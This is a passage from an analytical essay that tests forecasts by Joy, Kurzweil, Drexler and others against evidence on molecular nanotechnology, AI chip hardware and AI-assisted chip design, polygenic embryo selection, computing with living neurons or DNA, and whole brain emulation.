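Experiments have shown that Smalley was wrong to call positioning impossible, but so far he has been right about the short list. In 2003 Seizo Morita's group in Osaka used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another in the gap, without the "magic fingers" Smalley had said would be needed. In 2012 Michelle Simmons's group in Australia used a scanning tunnelling microscope to position a single phosphorus atom in silicon as the working part of a transistor. But the transistor worked only near absolute zero, and a microscope tip handles only a few atoms at a time, far short of a million placements a second.

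Chemists have made more progress in solution. In 2017, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a molecule with an arm that carries a second molecule between two reaction sites. By choosing the order of the moves, the chemists could make any of four products. They had to add fresh chemicals for every step, and the molecule cannot build anything like itself.

The protein route has made the most progress, largely because of AI. In November 2003, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published Top7, a protein with a fold not seen in nature, whose structure matched the computer design almost atom for atom. Designs like this took great effort and often failed. In 2023 the laboratory released RFdiffusion, a neural network that starts from a random cloud of amino-acid positions and removes the randomness step by step until a plausible protein backbone appears.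 A second network proposes a chain of amino acids that should fold into that backbone, and a structure predictor such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold checks the proposal before anyone makes the protein. Baker's group has used these methods to design enzymes, and had earlier designed a protein axle that sits inside a protein ring. Random jostling can turn the ring on the axle, but nothing drives it in one direction.

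Drexler was therefore right that protein design would prove manageable. Nobody has yet built the next device in his plan, a protein machine that follows a program and positions reactive molecules to build something other than a protein. Joy thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was "quite likely within the next 20 years", or by about 2020. So far, AI has mostly helped nanotechnology rather than the reverse, which is one of the two orders of events that Kurzweil considered, and that AI ran on ordinary chips.

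### Joy's forecast in numbers

The processor in a typical personal computer of 2000 ran through around a billion cycles and did roughly 10^9 arithmetic operations each second. Joy's millionfold gain by 2030 therefore means about 10^15 operations a second.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the company's first chip with Nvidia's GB200, among others, which makes the GB200 a reasonable example of a current AI accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic in neural networks. Its speed depends on how many binary digits (bits) each number has. Nvidia's peak figures for a single accelerator are roughly these:

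| Size of number | Operations a second | Multiple of a PC of 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 bits | 10^16 | 10 million |
| 8 bits | 5 × 10^15 | 5 million |
| 16 bits | 2.5 × 10^15 | 2.5 million |
| 64 bits | 4 × 10^13 | 40,000 |

Programs in 2000 normally used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Computing power on 64-bit numbers has doubled about 15 times in 25 years, slightly behind Joy's schedule of one doubling every 18 months. On the 16-bit numbers common in training neural networks, the industry passed his target about five years early.

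Chips can multiply short numbers faster because the circuitry for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) multiplies 8-bit numbers at full speed, an 8-bit number by a 16-bit one at half speed, and two 16-bit numbers at a quarter of full speed. Neural networks can tolerate the rounding because their output depends on many weights at once. A weather forecast or a bridge calculation may not tolerate it, so Joy's machine does not yet exist for that kind of work.

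A personal computer cost perhaps $2,000 in 2000, and one of these accelerators costs around $35,000. Per dollar, the 16-bit gain is therefore about 140,000-fold, or 17 doublings, very nearly one every 18 months. Joy did not specify a price, but Kurzweil's curve reached 2 × 10^16 calculations a second for $1,000 around 2023. The GB200 provides about 7 × 10^13 for that money at 16 bits, 280 times less, and even at 4 bits it falls short by a factor of 70. Gaming cards are cheaper per operation, but they also fall short.

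Silicon and lithography delivered nearly all of the gain. Intel's Pentium 4, released in November 2000, had 42 million transistors, and the Nvidia chip has 208 billion, about 5,000 times as many. The remaining factor of 500 comes mainly from using numbers with fewer bits and devoting more of the chip to arithmetic. A general-purpose processor uses most of its transistors to store data and schedule instructions. The first TPU instead had a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers all working at once. *Revealing Untapped DSP Optimization Potentials for FPGA-Based Systolic Matrix Engines* (2024) gives its peak as 92 trillion operations a second. If each multiplier does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, that takes about 700 million cycles a second, fewer than a good PC ran in 2000.

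Molecular electronics, which had changed Joy's mind about the future of computing, contributed nothing to the growth in computing power. Joy expected it to become "enormously lucrative within this decade". In 2002 Bell Labs dismissed Jan Hendrik Schön, one of the field's stars, after an inquiry found that he had invented data, including data on molecular transistors. Carbon nanotubes, which Kurzweil favored, did a little better. In 2019 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a working processor with about 14,000 nanotube transistors. Kurzweil was also partly right about three-dimensional circuits, since manufacturers now stack memory chips in many layers, though the chips are made from silicon.

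Nanotechnology was necessary for today's AI only if the word covers the making of very small transistors. Assemblers and circuits made of single molecules played no part. Under the broad definition, nanotechnology's role in the joint claim amounts to the fact that computers need chips.

### How much computing a brain does

The hardware premise compares machines with brains, but estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously. Moravec started from the retina, whose job he understood from his work on robot vision. He estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions a second to detect edges and movement as well as a retina does. Because the brain is about 75,000 times heavier, he scaled this up to around 10^14 instructions a second, a two-hundredth of Kurzweil's figure.

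The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several methods of estimation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One method multiplies the number of signals that cross connections between neurons each second, 10^13 to 10^15, by 1 to 100 operations per signal. Another calculates an upper limit on the brain's computation from its power consumption and the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit. Carlsmith concluded that, with the right software, 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is less than 10 per cent.

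At 16-bit precision, one GB200 exceeds both Moravec's figure and Carlsmith's central one, and eight match Kurzweil's. Spread over five years, the $35,000 price of an accelerator comes to 80 cents an hour before electricity, which is cheap. Carlsmith's higher figure of 10^21 would take 400,000 accelerators costing $14 billion, which is expensive but within reach. If each accelerator uses 2,000 watts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a one-gigawatt data centre can run half a million of them.

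Counting operations leaves out memory. Storing the brain's 10^14 connections at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, about as much as 500 accelerators hold. However, AI models seem to need far fewer connections than the brain has. Kimi K2.5, one of the models on which OpenAI tested its chip, has about a trillion weights, or one for every hundred connections in a brain. The hardware premise therefore holds on most estimates. Uncertainty about the brain also matters less than it did in 2000, because engineers can now measure how much hardware a capable AI model uses without knowing what a brain would need.

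### Chips designed with AI

A machine that designs its successor might also design the chips the successor runs on. AI systems have helped design chips since about 2020, beginning with the layout of the parts.

Google DeepMind's AlphaChip treats chip layout as a game. It places a chip's large blocks on an empty grid one at a time, then receives a score based on the length of the wires and how crowded the blocks and wires are. Training strengthens the choices that led to good scores. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes layouts that are as good as human ones or better, take hours instead of weeks or months, and have been used in every generation of the TPU since 2020. According to the technology news site The Decoder, AlphaChip placed 10 blocks on the v5e TPU and shortened the wires by 3.2 per cent compared with human experts' layouts. On the later Trillium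 TPU, it placed 25 blocks.

Outside researchers have not been able to confirm that AlphaChip is better than older methods. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared it with human layouts and with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and accepts some bad changes early on to avoid getting stuck. Google researchers had complained that an earlier version of the study used too little computing power, skipped the pre-training on other chips that AlphaChip needs, and tested out-of-date chip technology. The new version used Google's own pre-trained model, twice the suggested number of training rounds, and designs for a modern 7-nanometre process. Annealing and human experts still did better, with far fewer resources. AlphaChip may still work well on Google's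 own chips, whose designs are secret, but the public evidence that it outperforms conventional software is weak.

Newer systems change the circuits themselves. Engineers describe a circuit in a language that resembles computer code, so a language model can rewrite it. Other programs can then check that the new version does the same job and estimate its size and power use. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to code, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit the system proposed for the next generation of TPUs. Dean calls the design counterintuitive but efficient and says Google built it into the silicon. He describes this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies", but gives no figure for the efficiency gain.

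OpenAI gives figures in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026). Its engineers began using GPT-4o on Jalapeño, the company's first chip, early in 2025. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 summarises the results in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026). One redesigned multiplier took up about 15 per cent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Overall, OpenAI estimates that the models' changes cut circuit area by about 13 per cent in the chip's vector units and 10 per cent in its matrix units. OpenAI then worked with the chipmaker AMD on important blocks of AMD's leading graphics processor, which people had already optimised heavily. The models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14 per cent. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture.

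OpenAI equates the AMD work to a year of ordinary design progress in under five months. A doubling every 18 months produces a 14 per cent gain in about three and a half months, so improvements of this size keep the old trend going but do not by themselves make it steeper. Most of Jalapeño's advantage must come from something other than smaller circuits. OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as on the Nvidia systems it chose for comparison, while shrinking a circuit by 13 per cent makes room for only 15 per cent more circuits. The rest probably comes from an architecture that people designed around language models to move as little data as possible.

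A program can score every one of these tasks, but not the decision about what sort of chip to build. The range of tasks is growing, though. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, reports plans for a specialised model that will itself operate the engineers' design software.

### Factories and electricity

AI has not yet made the whole process of designing, manufacturing and installing a chip quick. OpenAI credits AI with helping its team take the Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a design goes to the factory, in nine months. But OpenAI was using GPT-4o on Jalapeño early in 2025 and planned to start installing the chip by the end of 2026, well over a year and a half later. Google's engineers designed and manufactured the first TPU and installed it in data centres in 15 months, without help from language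 models. The comparison is a little unfair because Jalapeño is a far more complicated chip.

Manufacturing accounts for much of the delay. A silicon wafer spends three months or more in an advanced factory, and a new factory takes years to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. AI can speed up parts of this work. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve made lithography simulations at the company Substrate run several times faster. But AI can do little to shorten the time concrete takes to set or a wafer takes to pass through a thousand steps. An assembler would greatly reduce these delays if, as the Foresight Institute expects, a nanofactory could make complex products, including more nanofactories, in hours or days.

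Jalapeño also does only part of the work of producing a successor. OpenAI did not design it for training new models and still depends heavily on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). The chip may help with training indirectly, because a model in the later stages of training spends much of its time attempting problems, the sort of work Jalapeño does well.

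Electricity is now the tightest limit on computing power. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI is short of power for its data centres, not money or floor space, and Jon Peddie Research quotes Nvidia making the same point about data centres in general. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD processors, which would draw about the output of six large nuclear reactors. AMD expected the first processors to come online in the second half of 2026. When power is scarce, a chip that does 1.5 times as much work per watt adds as much computing as 50 per cent more generating capacity would, and engineers can design the chip sooner than a utility can build the power stations. By Drexler's figures, his mechanical processor would perform about 8,000 times as many operations per watt as a GB200 does at 16 bits, though no one has yet found a way to build it.

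## Genetic engineering and living cells as a source of intelligence

Genetic engineering contributed nothing to today's AI chips or the training methods that run on them, but it could still help produce a machine that designs its successors. Parents could use it to have more intelligent children, some of whom would grow up to design better machines, or engineers could build computers out of living brain cells.

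Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than creating an artificial mind, since the human brain already works. Most of his suggestions linked people with computers, but he also proposed letting developing animal brains access complex simulated neural structures, which might give the animals interesting new abilities. Companies have since taken the simpler approach of choosing between embryos.

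### Choosing between embryos

Thousands of DNA variants influence intelligence, and nearly all have tiny effects. To estimate these effects, researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people and measure how strongly each variant goes with higher results. A polygenic score adds up the estimates for one person:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Here x₁ is the number of copies of the first variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and b₁ is the estimated effect of each copy in IQ points. The researchers do not need to know what a variant does. It may not even cause the difference in IQ, because a variant with no effect predicts almost as well if people usually inherit it together with the real cause.

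In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory. A clinic can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA, calculate the scores and transfer the embryo with the highest. Compared with choosing at random,

expected gain = m × s,

where m is the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and s is the standard deviation of the score among siblings, in IQ points. For ten embryos, m is 1.54.

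Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed that s was 7.5 points, which gives a gain of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, for ten embryos. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their results, describes 7.5 as conservative because the IQs of siblings have a standard deviation of 7 to 11 points. But much of that variation isn't genetic, and real scores capture only part of the genetic variation.

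IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, so a score that explains a fraction r of the variance has a variance of 15² × r. Siblings have half the genetic variance of unrelated people because they have the same two parents, so the score's standard deviation among siblings is s = 15 × √(r/2). If the score explains 10 per cent of the variance, s is about 3.4 points, and choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gains about 5 points.

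| Variance explained | Spread among siblings | Gain from ten embryos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.4 points | 3.7 points |
| 10% | 3.4 points | 5.2 points |
| 14% | 4.0 points | 6.1 points |
| 19% | 4.6 points | 7.1 points |
| 33% | 6.1 points | 9.4 points |
| 50% | 7.5 points | 11.5 points |

Shulman and Bostrom's assumption corresponds to the bottom row, a perfect score in a population where genes account for half the variation in IQ. A couple with a thousand embryos would gain only about twice as much as a couple with ten, because the expected maximum of a thousand draws is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

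### What the scores achieve

*What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, January 2026) reported that polygenic scores can explain up to 18 per cent of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes. However, most such studies compare unrelated people. A person with a high score may also have grown up in a richer home or gone to a better school, which inflates the score's apparent effect. Embryos from the same couple would all grow up in the same home, so parents choosing among them can gain only from the direct effect of the genes.

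In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev used a large study of siblings to estimate the limit of selecting embryos for IQ. With unlimited data, a standard polygenic score would explain about 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families, and choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add 6 points. For comparison, when one person takes an IQ test twice, a month apart, the results typically differ by 8 points. The best existing score Gusev could find explained only 4.9 per cent of the within-family variance.

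Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes a model that the American startup Nucleus Genomics presented in September 2026. The model uses about seven million genetic variants and explained about 19 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability when the company tested it on some 40,000 siblings. Nucleus quotes a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who would otherwise have picked at random should expect to gain half of that, about 7.2 points, which agrees with the formula.

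Part of the disagreement is probably about measurement. A test that lasts a few minutes gives a noisy result, so a genetic score appears to predict ability less well than it does. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the correlation between the genetic score and the test result by the square root of the test's reliability. If the correlation is 0.36 and the reliability is 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.46, and the variance explained rises from 13 to about 22 per cent. The correction is reasonable, since parents care about a child's ability rather than one test result, but any error in the reliability estimate also makes the predicted gain wrong.

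Nobody has checked these predictions against the adult IQs of children chosen in this way. The National Advertising Division, a US self-regulatory body, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reported that the company would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that there was too little evidence of safety and effectiveness to offer patients polygenic screening at all. Even for disease, a less controversial aim, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* notes that scores work less well among relatives and that nobody has fully tested them on embryos.

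The gains are smaller still in practice, since few couples have ten healthy embryos. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen puts the typical number at around five. The best one may not survive freezing, or may fail to implant. With the best score available in 2016, the theoretical gain was about 3 points, but when Branwen modelled two groups of real IVF patients, it fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

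A small rise in average IQ can still matter for research, because it has a proportionally larger effect on the number of people with very high IQs. Suppose that all American couples who use IVF raised their children's average IQ by five points. The share of those children with an IQ above 145 would nearly triple, from 0.135 per cent to 0.38 per cent. Because IVF children make up roughly 3 per cent of American births, the number of children above 145 nationwide would rise by only about 5 per cent.

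### Twenty-five years per generation

Those children would then have to grow up, and people usually start research careers in their twenties. Branwen dates the first baby from this kind of polygenic selection to mid-2020, so the oldest is about six. A second generation, with cleverer geneticists improving the technique, would take another 20 to 30 years. Even a child conceived when Joy's essay appeared in 2000 would only now be finishing a doctorate. By contrast, AI's large improvement on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test took eight months.

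Shulman and Bostrom thought embryo selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They expected much more from iterated embryo selection, which would produce several generations of embryos in the laboratory. Scientists would choose the embryos with the highest scores, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs within about six months, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat.

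If each round added five points, ten rounds would add 50 points in about five years. Later rounds would probably add less, because selection uses up the variation among the embryos. The reshuffling of DNA in each round would also separate some of the variants in the score from the real causes. Nobody knows whether a score that works for ordinary people would still work so far outside the normal range. Shulman and Bostrom also warned of inbreeding. Scientists could limit it by starting with many donors, but the children would then be less closely related to their parents.

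Branwen thought iterated selection was more than ten years away and depended on fundamental advances in biology. The technique removes the delay between rounds, but the last embryo still needs about two decades to become an engineer.

Editing would let scientists change DNA directly instead of waiting for good combinations to occur by chance. It requires more knowledge than selection, because changing a variant that is only correlated with a causal one has no effect. Each variant's effect is also very small. If 1,000 equally common variants together explained 10 per cent of the variance in IQ, each copy would add about 0.2 points, and an embryo would need about 25 correct edits to gain 5 points. Branwen listed three further problems: editing could not yet make more than a few different changes at once, it could damage DNA elsewhere in the genome, and the delivery method could itself harm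 the cell.

*Why 'great genes' matter for the American economy* reports that parents are paying up to $50,000 for genetic tests sold as predictors of IQ, and that one motive behind the movement for more intelligent children is the fear that managing AI safely will take greater human intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, was less sure in *New Paper* (2013) that greater intelligence would help. Cleverer people might be wiser about AI, but they might also build dangerous AI sooner, because that work is easier to divide among many researchers than the work of making AI safe. Either way, these children would grow up too late to affect decisions about AI in the next twenty years.

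### Pearce's biological explosion

The philosopher David Pearce argued in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that biology could produce its own intelligence explosion, which would depend on adults editing their own genes. He agreed that changing embryos is slow, and wrote that gains across generations would take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years" and would not amount to a "BioSingularity".

Pearce expects that later this century people will add, delete and rewrite genes in their own bodies, first one at a time and later by the hundred. They would also grow new neurons and enlarge their skulls to make room. AI would simulate each change before anyone tried it, and the editing software would be easy to use, so most people would not need to understand the DNA itself. People who had improved their intelligence would be better at finding the next improvement. Vinge and Good described this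 feedback loop for machines, but here people would be redesigning themselves.

Pearce cited a 1999 experiment in which Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene called NR2B. The mice learned better but were later found to be more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggested that a person who copied the experiment could counteract this by changing a second gene, SCN9A, which affects how strongly people feel pain. He accepted that the complications of making many changes "soon snowball" and that proper trials would take decades, but argued that self-experimenters would not wait for trials.

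But a person who skips the trials and edits a gene still has to wait to see what the edit does, perhaps for years if the harm is slow to appear. An adult's brain has finished most of its growth, so a variant that acts before birth may do nothing for someone who acquires it at 30. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editor designed to correct a single faulty letter of DNA in the liver, one of the easiest organs to reach. Pearce's plan requires hundreds of changes across billions of brain cells.

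The loop also depends on AI good enough to predict what hundreds of genetic changes would do to a brain. Such AI could probably help improve AI too, and engineers can test a change to a program in hours or days. Pearce himself noted that people can copy software without limit and edit, test and debug it cheaply. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took biological enhancement seriously but judged that machines ultimately have far greater potential.

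Pearce doubted that computers alone could surpass human intelligence, because he held that they are unconscious "zombies" and that consciousness plays an essential role in the mind. He thought people and AI would therefore probably merge. As with Searle's argument, a lack of consciousness would not prevent computers from designing better ones unless the design work needed insights that only conscious minds can have. AI's recent results in mathematics and chip design make such a need less likely.

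### Neurons on a chip

One reason to build computers out of neurons is that a human brain needs only about 15 watts of electricity. Another, according to Nield (2026) in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, is that brains still handle unfamiliar situations better than AI does.

Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs published the best-known experiment, DishBrain, in 2022. They grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with tiny electrodes that can stimulate the cells and detect their electrical pulses. A computer ran a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. It signaled the ball's position to the neurons by sending pulses through different electrodes at different rates. It moved the paddle up or down depending on which of two other areas of the chip was more active.

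Hitting a ball does not in itself reward neurons in a dish, so the researchers needed some equivalent of reward. The computer gave the cells a short, regular burst of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of random stimulation when it missed. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper, has a theory that brains act to make their input more predictable. If cells in a dish do the same, patterns of activity that lead to misses should die out.

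Within 20-minute sessions, the average number of hits before a miss was higher after the first five minutes than during them. Cultures that received no feedback did not improve in the same way, which is good evidence that the feedback mattered. But the rallies stayed short, and any ordinary Pong program plays far better. The researchers also wrote that the cells showed "sentience", and about 30 scientists objected to the word in the same journal. Cortical Labs now advertises that the neurons "taught themselves" to play. Nobody set the connections between the cells, but people designed the input, output and feedback.

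The company's commercial machine, the CL1, keeps neurons alive on a chip and lets customers run programs on them. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* gives the price, which is about the same as a leading AI accelerator's. Doom, a shooting game from 1993, is much harder than Pong because the player has to find a way through a maze of rooms. Hashemi (2026), in *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*, reported that the cells could play it but were "not very good at it".

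Other groups use brain organoids, small balls of tissue grown from human stem cells. An organoid contains several types of brain cell in three dimensions, so it resembles a brain more closely than a flat layer of neurons does. In 2023 Feng Guo's group at Indiana University used one to tell apart recordings of eight people speaking Japanese vowels. The researchers turned each recording into a pattern of electrical pulses, and an ordinary program learned to identify the speaker from the organoid's response, reaching about 78 per cent accuracy. The tissue transforms the signal and the software does at least some of the learning, so a fair test has to measure how well the software would do without the tissue.

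Several new results appeared in the autumn of 2026. McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, reported that millimetre-wide organoids classified Braille characters with up to 83 per cent accuracy when researchers combined the responses of more than one organoid. Cortical Labs used its neurons to guide first a character in a virtual world and then a robot dog. Thompson (2026), in *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*, described a system that links 15 CL1s. The units divided the work and did better together on tests that included recognising symbols and steering a character. The AI they were compared with was a deep Q-network, a type of learning program that DeepMind introduced in 2013, not one of the large models of 2026.

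Computing with living neurons is still done on a tiny scale. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) describes a rack in Singapore with 16 million human neurons, about one five-thousandth of the number in a human brain. By Kurzweil's method of counting, the rack performs 3.2 × 10^12 calculations a second. A single GB200 accelerator performs nearly 800 times as many at 16-bit precision.

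Living neurons have not saved energy on a chip either. A CL1 draws around 30 watts, nearly all of it for the equipment that keeps the cells alive and communicates with them. At 800,000 neurons per unit, matching the number in a human brain would take over 100,000 units and about three megawatts. Larger systems could share pumps and heaters, which should reduce the power needed per neuron. *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) lists short lifespan, poor reproducibility, limited processing power and the difficulty of connecting tissue to electronics among the remaining problems.

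Better engineering will not make neurons fast. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an AI chip runs about two billion cycles a second. A computer made of human neurons would therefore think at roughly human speed, contrary to the premise that the machine would think faster than people. It could be larger than a brain, but even the fastest nerve fibres would take a tenth of a second to carry a signal across 12 metres. Training is also slow, because neurons have to play a simulated game in real time, while a program can practise it at thousands of times normal speed.

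No one can copy what the cells have learned, either, because it is stored in the physical connections between them rather than in a list of weights. It disappears when the cells die, which in a CL1 happens within about six months. Talavera and Ulmann list this kind of "mortal computing" as a possible benefit, since hardware that nobody needs to copy exactly can be cheaper and more efficient. But it is a serious handicap for a machine that designs its successors, because each new generation would have to grow its hardware and learn everything again.

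### Computing with DNA

DNA can also compute outside living cells. In 1994 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used it to find a route through seven cities that visited each one exactly once. He made short strands of DNA to represent the cities and the one-way roads between them. When he mixed trillions of copies, matching strands joined end to end and formed every possible route at once. He then filtered out strands with the wrong start, end or length, and those that missed a city. The strands joined quickly, but the whole experiment took seven days of laboratory work.

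The number of possible routes grows so fast that the method soon requires too much DNA. Juris Hartmanis calculated in 1995 that using it for 200 cities would take DNA weighing more than the Earth. Later researchers avoided trying every answer by building logic circuits in which DNA strands displace one another. In 2011, Lulu Qian and Erik Winfree used 130 strands to calculate the square roots of four-digit binary numbers, but each answer took up to ten hours. DNA circuits are more promising for medicine, where they could detect molecules inside a cell and respond there.

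## Copying a human brain into a machine

Genetic engineering would play a larger part in whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Of the proposed routes to a smarter-than-human machine, only this one would use all three technologies. Genetic and molecular tools would help to read the brain, software would model it, and advanced hardware, perhaps the molecular circuits Joy expected, would run the model. If emulation were the only way to build a machine with a human-level intellect, the strong form of the joint claim would look much more plausible.

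Emulation also seems to avoid the problem Lanier and Allen raised, that nobody knew how to write an intelligent program. Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* that engineers could copy a brain without understanding thought, just as a photocopier can copy a page without being able to read it. The engineers would have to know what the brain's parts are, how they connect and how each one responds to its neighbours. If they got all that right, the copy should think because the original does.

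### Scan, interpret, simulate

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) turned the idea into an engineering plan after a workshop in Oxford. It distinguished a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which does so through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer would either remember or not.

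The plan has three steps. The first is to scan the brain, which current methods do after death. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Second, software traces each neuron from image to image, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another) and estimates the strength of each. Third, a computer simulates the mapped brain, updating the state of every part from moment to moment. The model also needs a simulated body and surroundings, but Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that these would take only a small fraction of the computing power.

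The main uncertainty is how much detail the copy needs. A program that runs old video games on a new computer imitates the old machine's processor and memory but leaves out the electrons in its transistors, because their individual movements make no difference to the game. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and emulation requires the brain to have it at some level above single atoms. Turbulent water lacks it because small eddies keep changing the large ones. If the brain also lacks it, a model that omits the smallest parts will be inaccurate.

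Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. Most people at the workshop expected the right level to be one of the three in this table, and thought it would require imaging at a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The last column shows how many Nvidia GB200 accelerators it would take to do the arithmetic at 16-bit precision and peak speed.

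| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations a second | GB200s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 | 400 |
| Electrophysiology | Also the voltages and currents in each part of a cell | 10,000 | 10^22 | 4 million |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of chemicals in each part | 1 million | 10^25 | 4 billion |

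(The roadmap's own inputs for the first row, 10^15 connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps a second, multiply to 10^19, not 10^18.)

Sandberg and Bostrom forecast that $1 million would buy enough processing power for the spiking network by 2019 on an optimistic trend, or by 2042 on a cautious one. In 2026 that sum buys about 29 GB200s, which perform 7 × 10^16 operations a second, a fourteenth of what the network needs. The optimistic forecast was therefore wrong, but a government or a large company could easily afford the full amount, about $14 million.

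Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. A GB200 holds about 200 gigabytes, so storing the spiking network would take 40,000 of them, a hundred times as many as the arithmetic needs. Zanichelli and colleagues also identify memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware problems for emulating mammals. They estimate that a simple model of a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes. At that rate, 86 billion human neurons would need 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, or roughly 6,500 to 13,000 accelerators. AI companies already run data centres much larger than this, so the hardware for the simpler kinds of model exists, but the data to put in it is missing.

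### Tools made from genes

A dead brain shows which neurons connect, but not how they behave, so researchers also need recordings from living brains. Genetic engineering matters most here. Biologists can give an animal a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters a neuron, which happens when the neuron is active, and film the flashes through a microscope. Researchers have recorded this way from about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain, and from around a million neurons in a mouse, about 1 per cent of its total. The films usually have one to thirty frames a second, too few to catch every electrical pulse.

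Biologists use optogenetics to find out which neurons cause activity in others, because recordings alone cannot show this. They add a gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that a flash of light switches a chosen neuron on or off, and then observe how the others respond.

Expansion microscopy can also help with the scan. A gel soaks into the preserved tissue and swells, moving its molecules apart until an ordinary light microscope can show single synapses. Unlike an electron microscope, this method can also show which proteins are present, and those affect how strongly a synapse works. Molecular barcoding makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, so that software can recognise separate fragments as parts of the same cell.

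Genetic engineering speeds up brain mapping in animals. It would be harder to use on a person, because calcium sensors and genetic barcodes have to be put into living neurons. Someone who wanted to be copied this way would need gene therapy in billions of brain cells before death. Expansion microscopy does not require this, because technicians can stain the proteins after death.

AI has probably contributed as much to brain mapping as genetics has. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first map of a worm's nervous system cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. They attribute the drop to faster microscopes and AI that traces the cells.

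### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986, after about 15 years of work, John White and his colleagues published a map of its nervous system, called a connectome, pieced together from several worms. In the decades since, nobody has copied the worm in a machine, which suggests that a connectome alone is not enough to copy an animal.

The volunteers of OpenWorm have been trying to build a virtual worm since 2011. Their worm can crawl, but it cannot yet find food or learn, and in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the nervous system sends signals to the body but receives none back. In BAAIWorm, which appeared in 2024, signals travel both ways. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, along with 96 muscles, and the virtual worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. Instead of measuring the strengths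 of the synapses, its makers had a program adjust them until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

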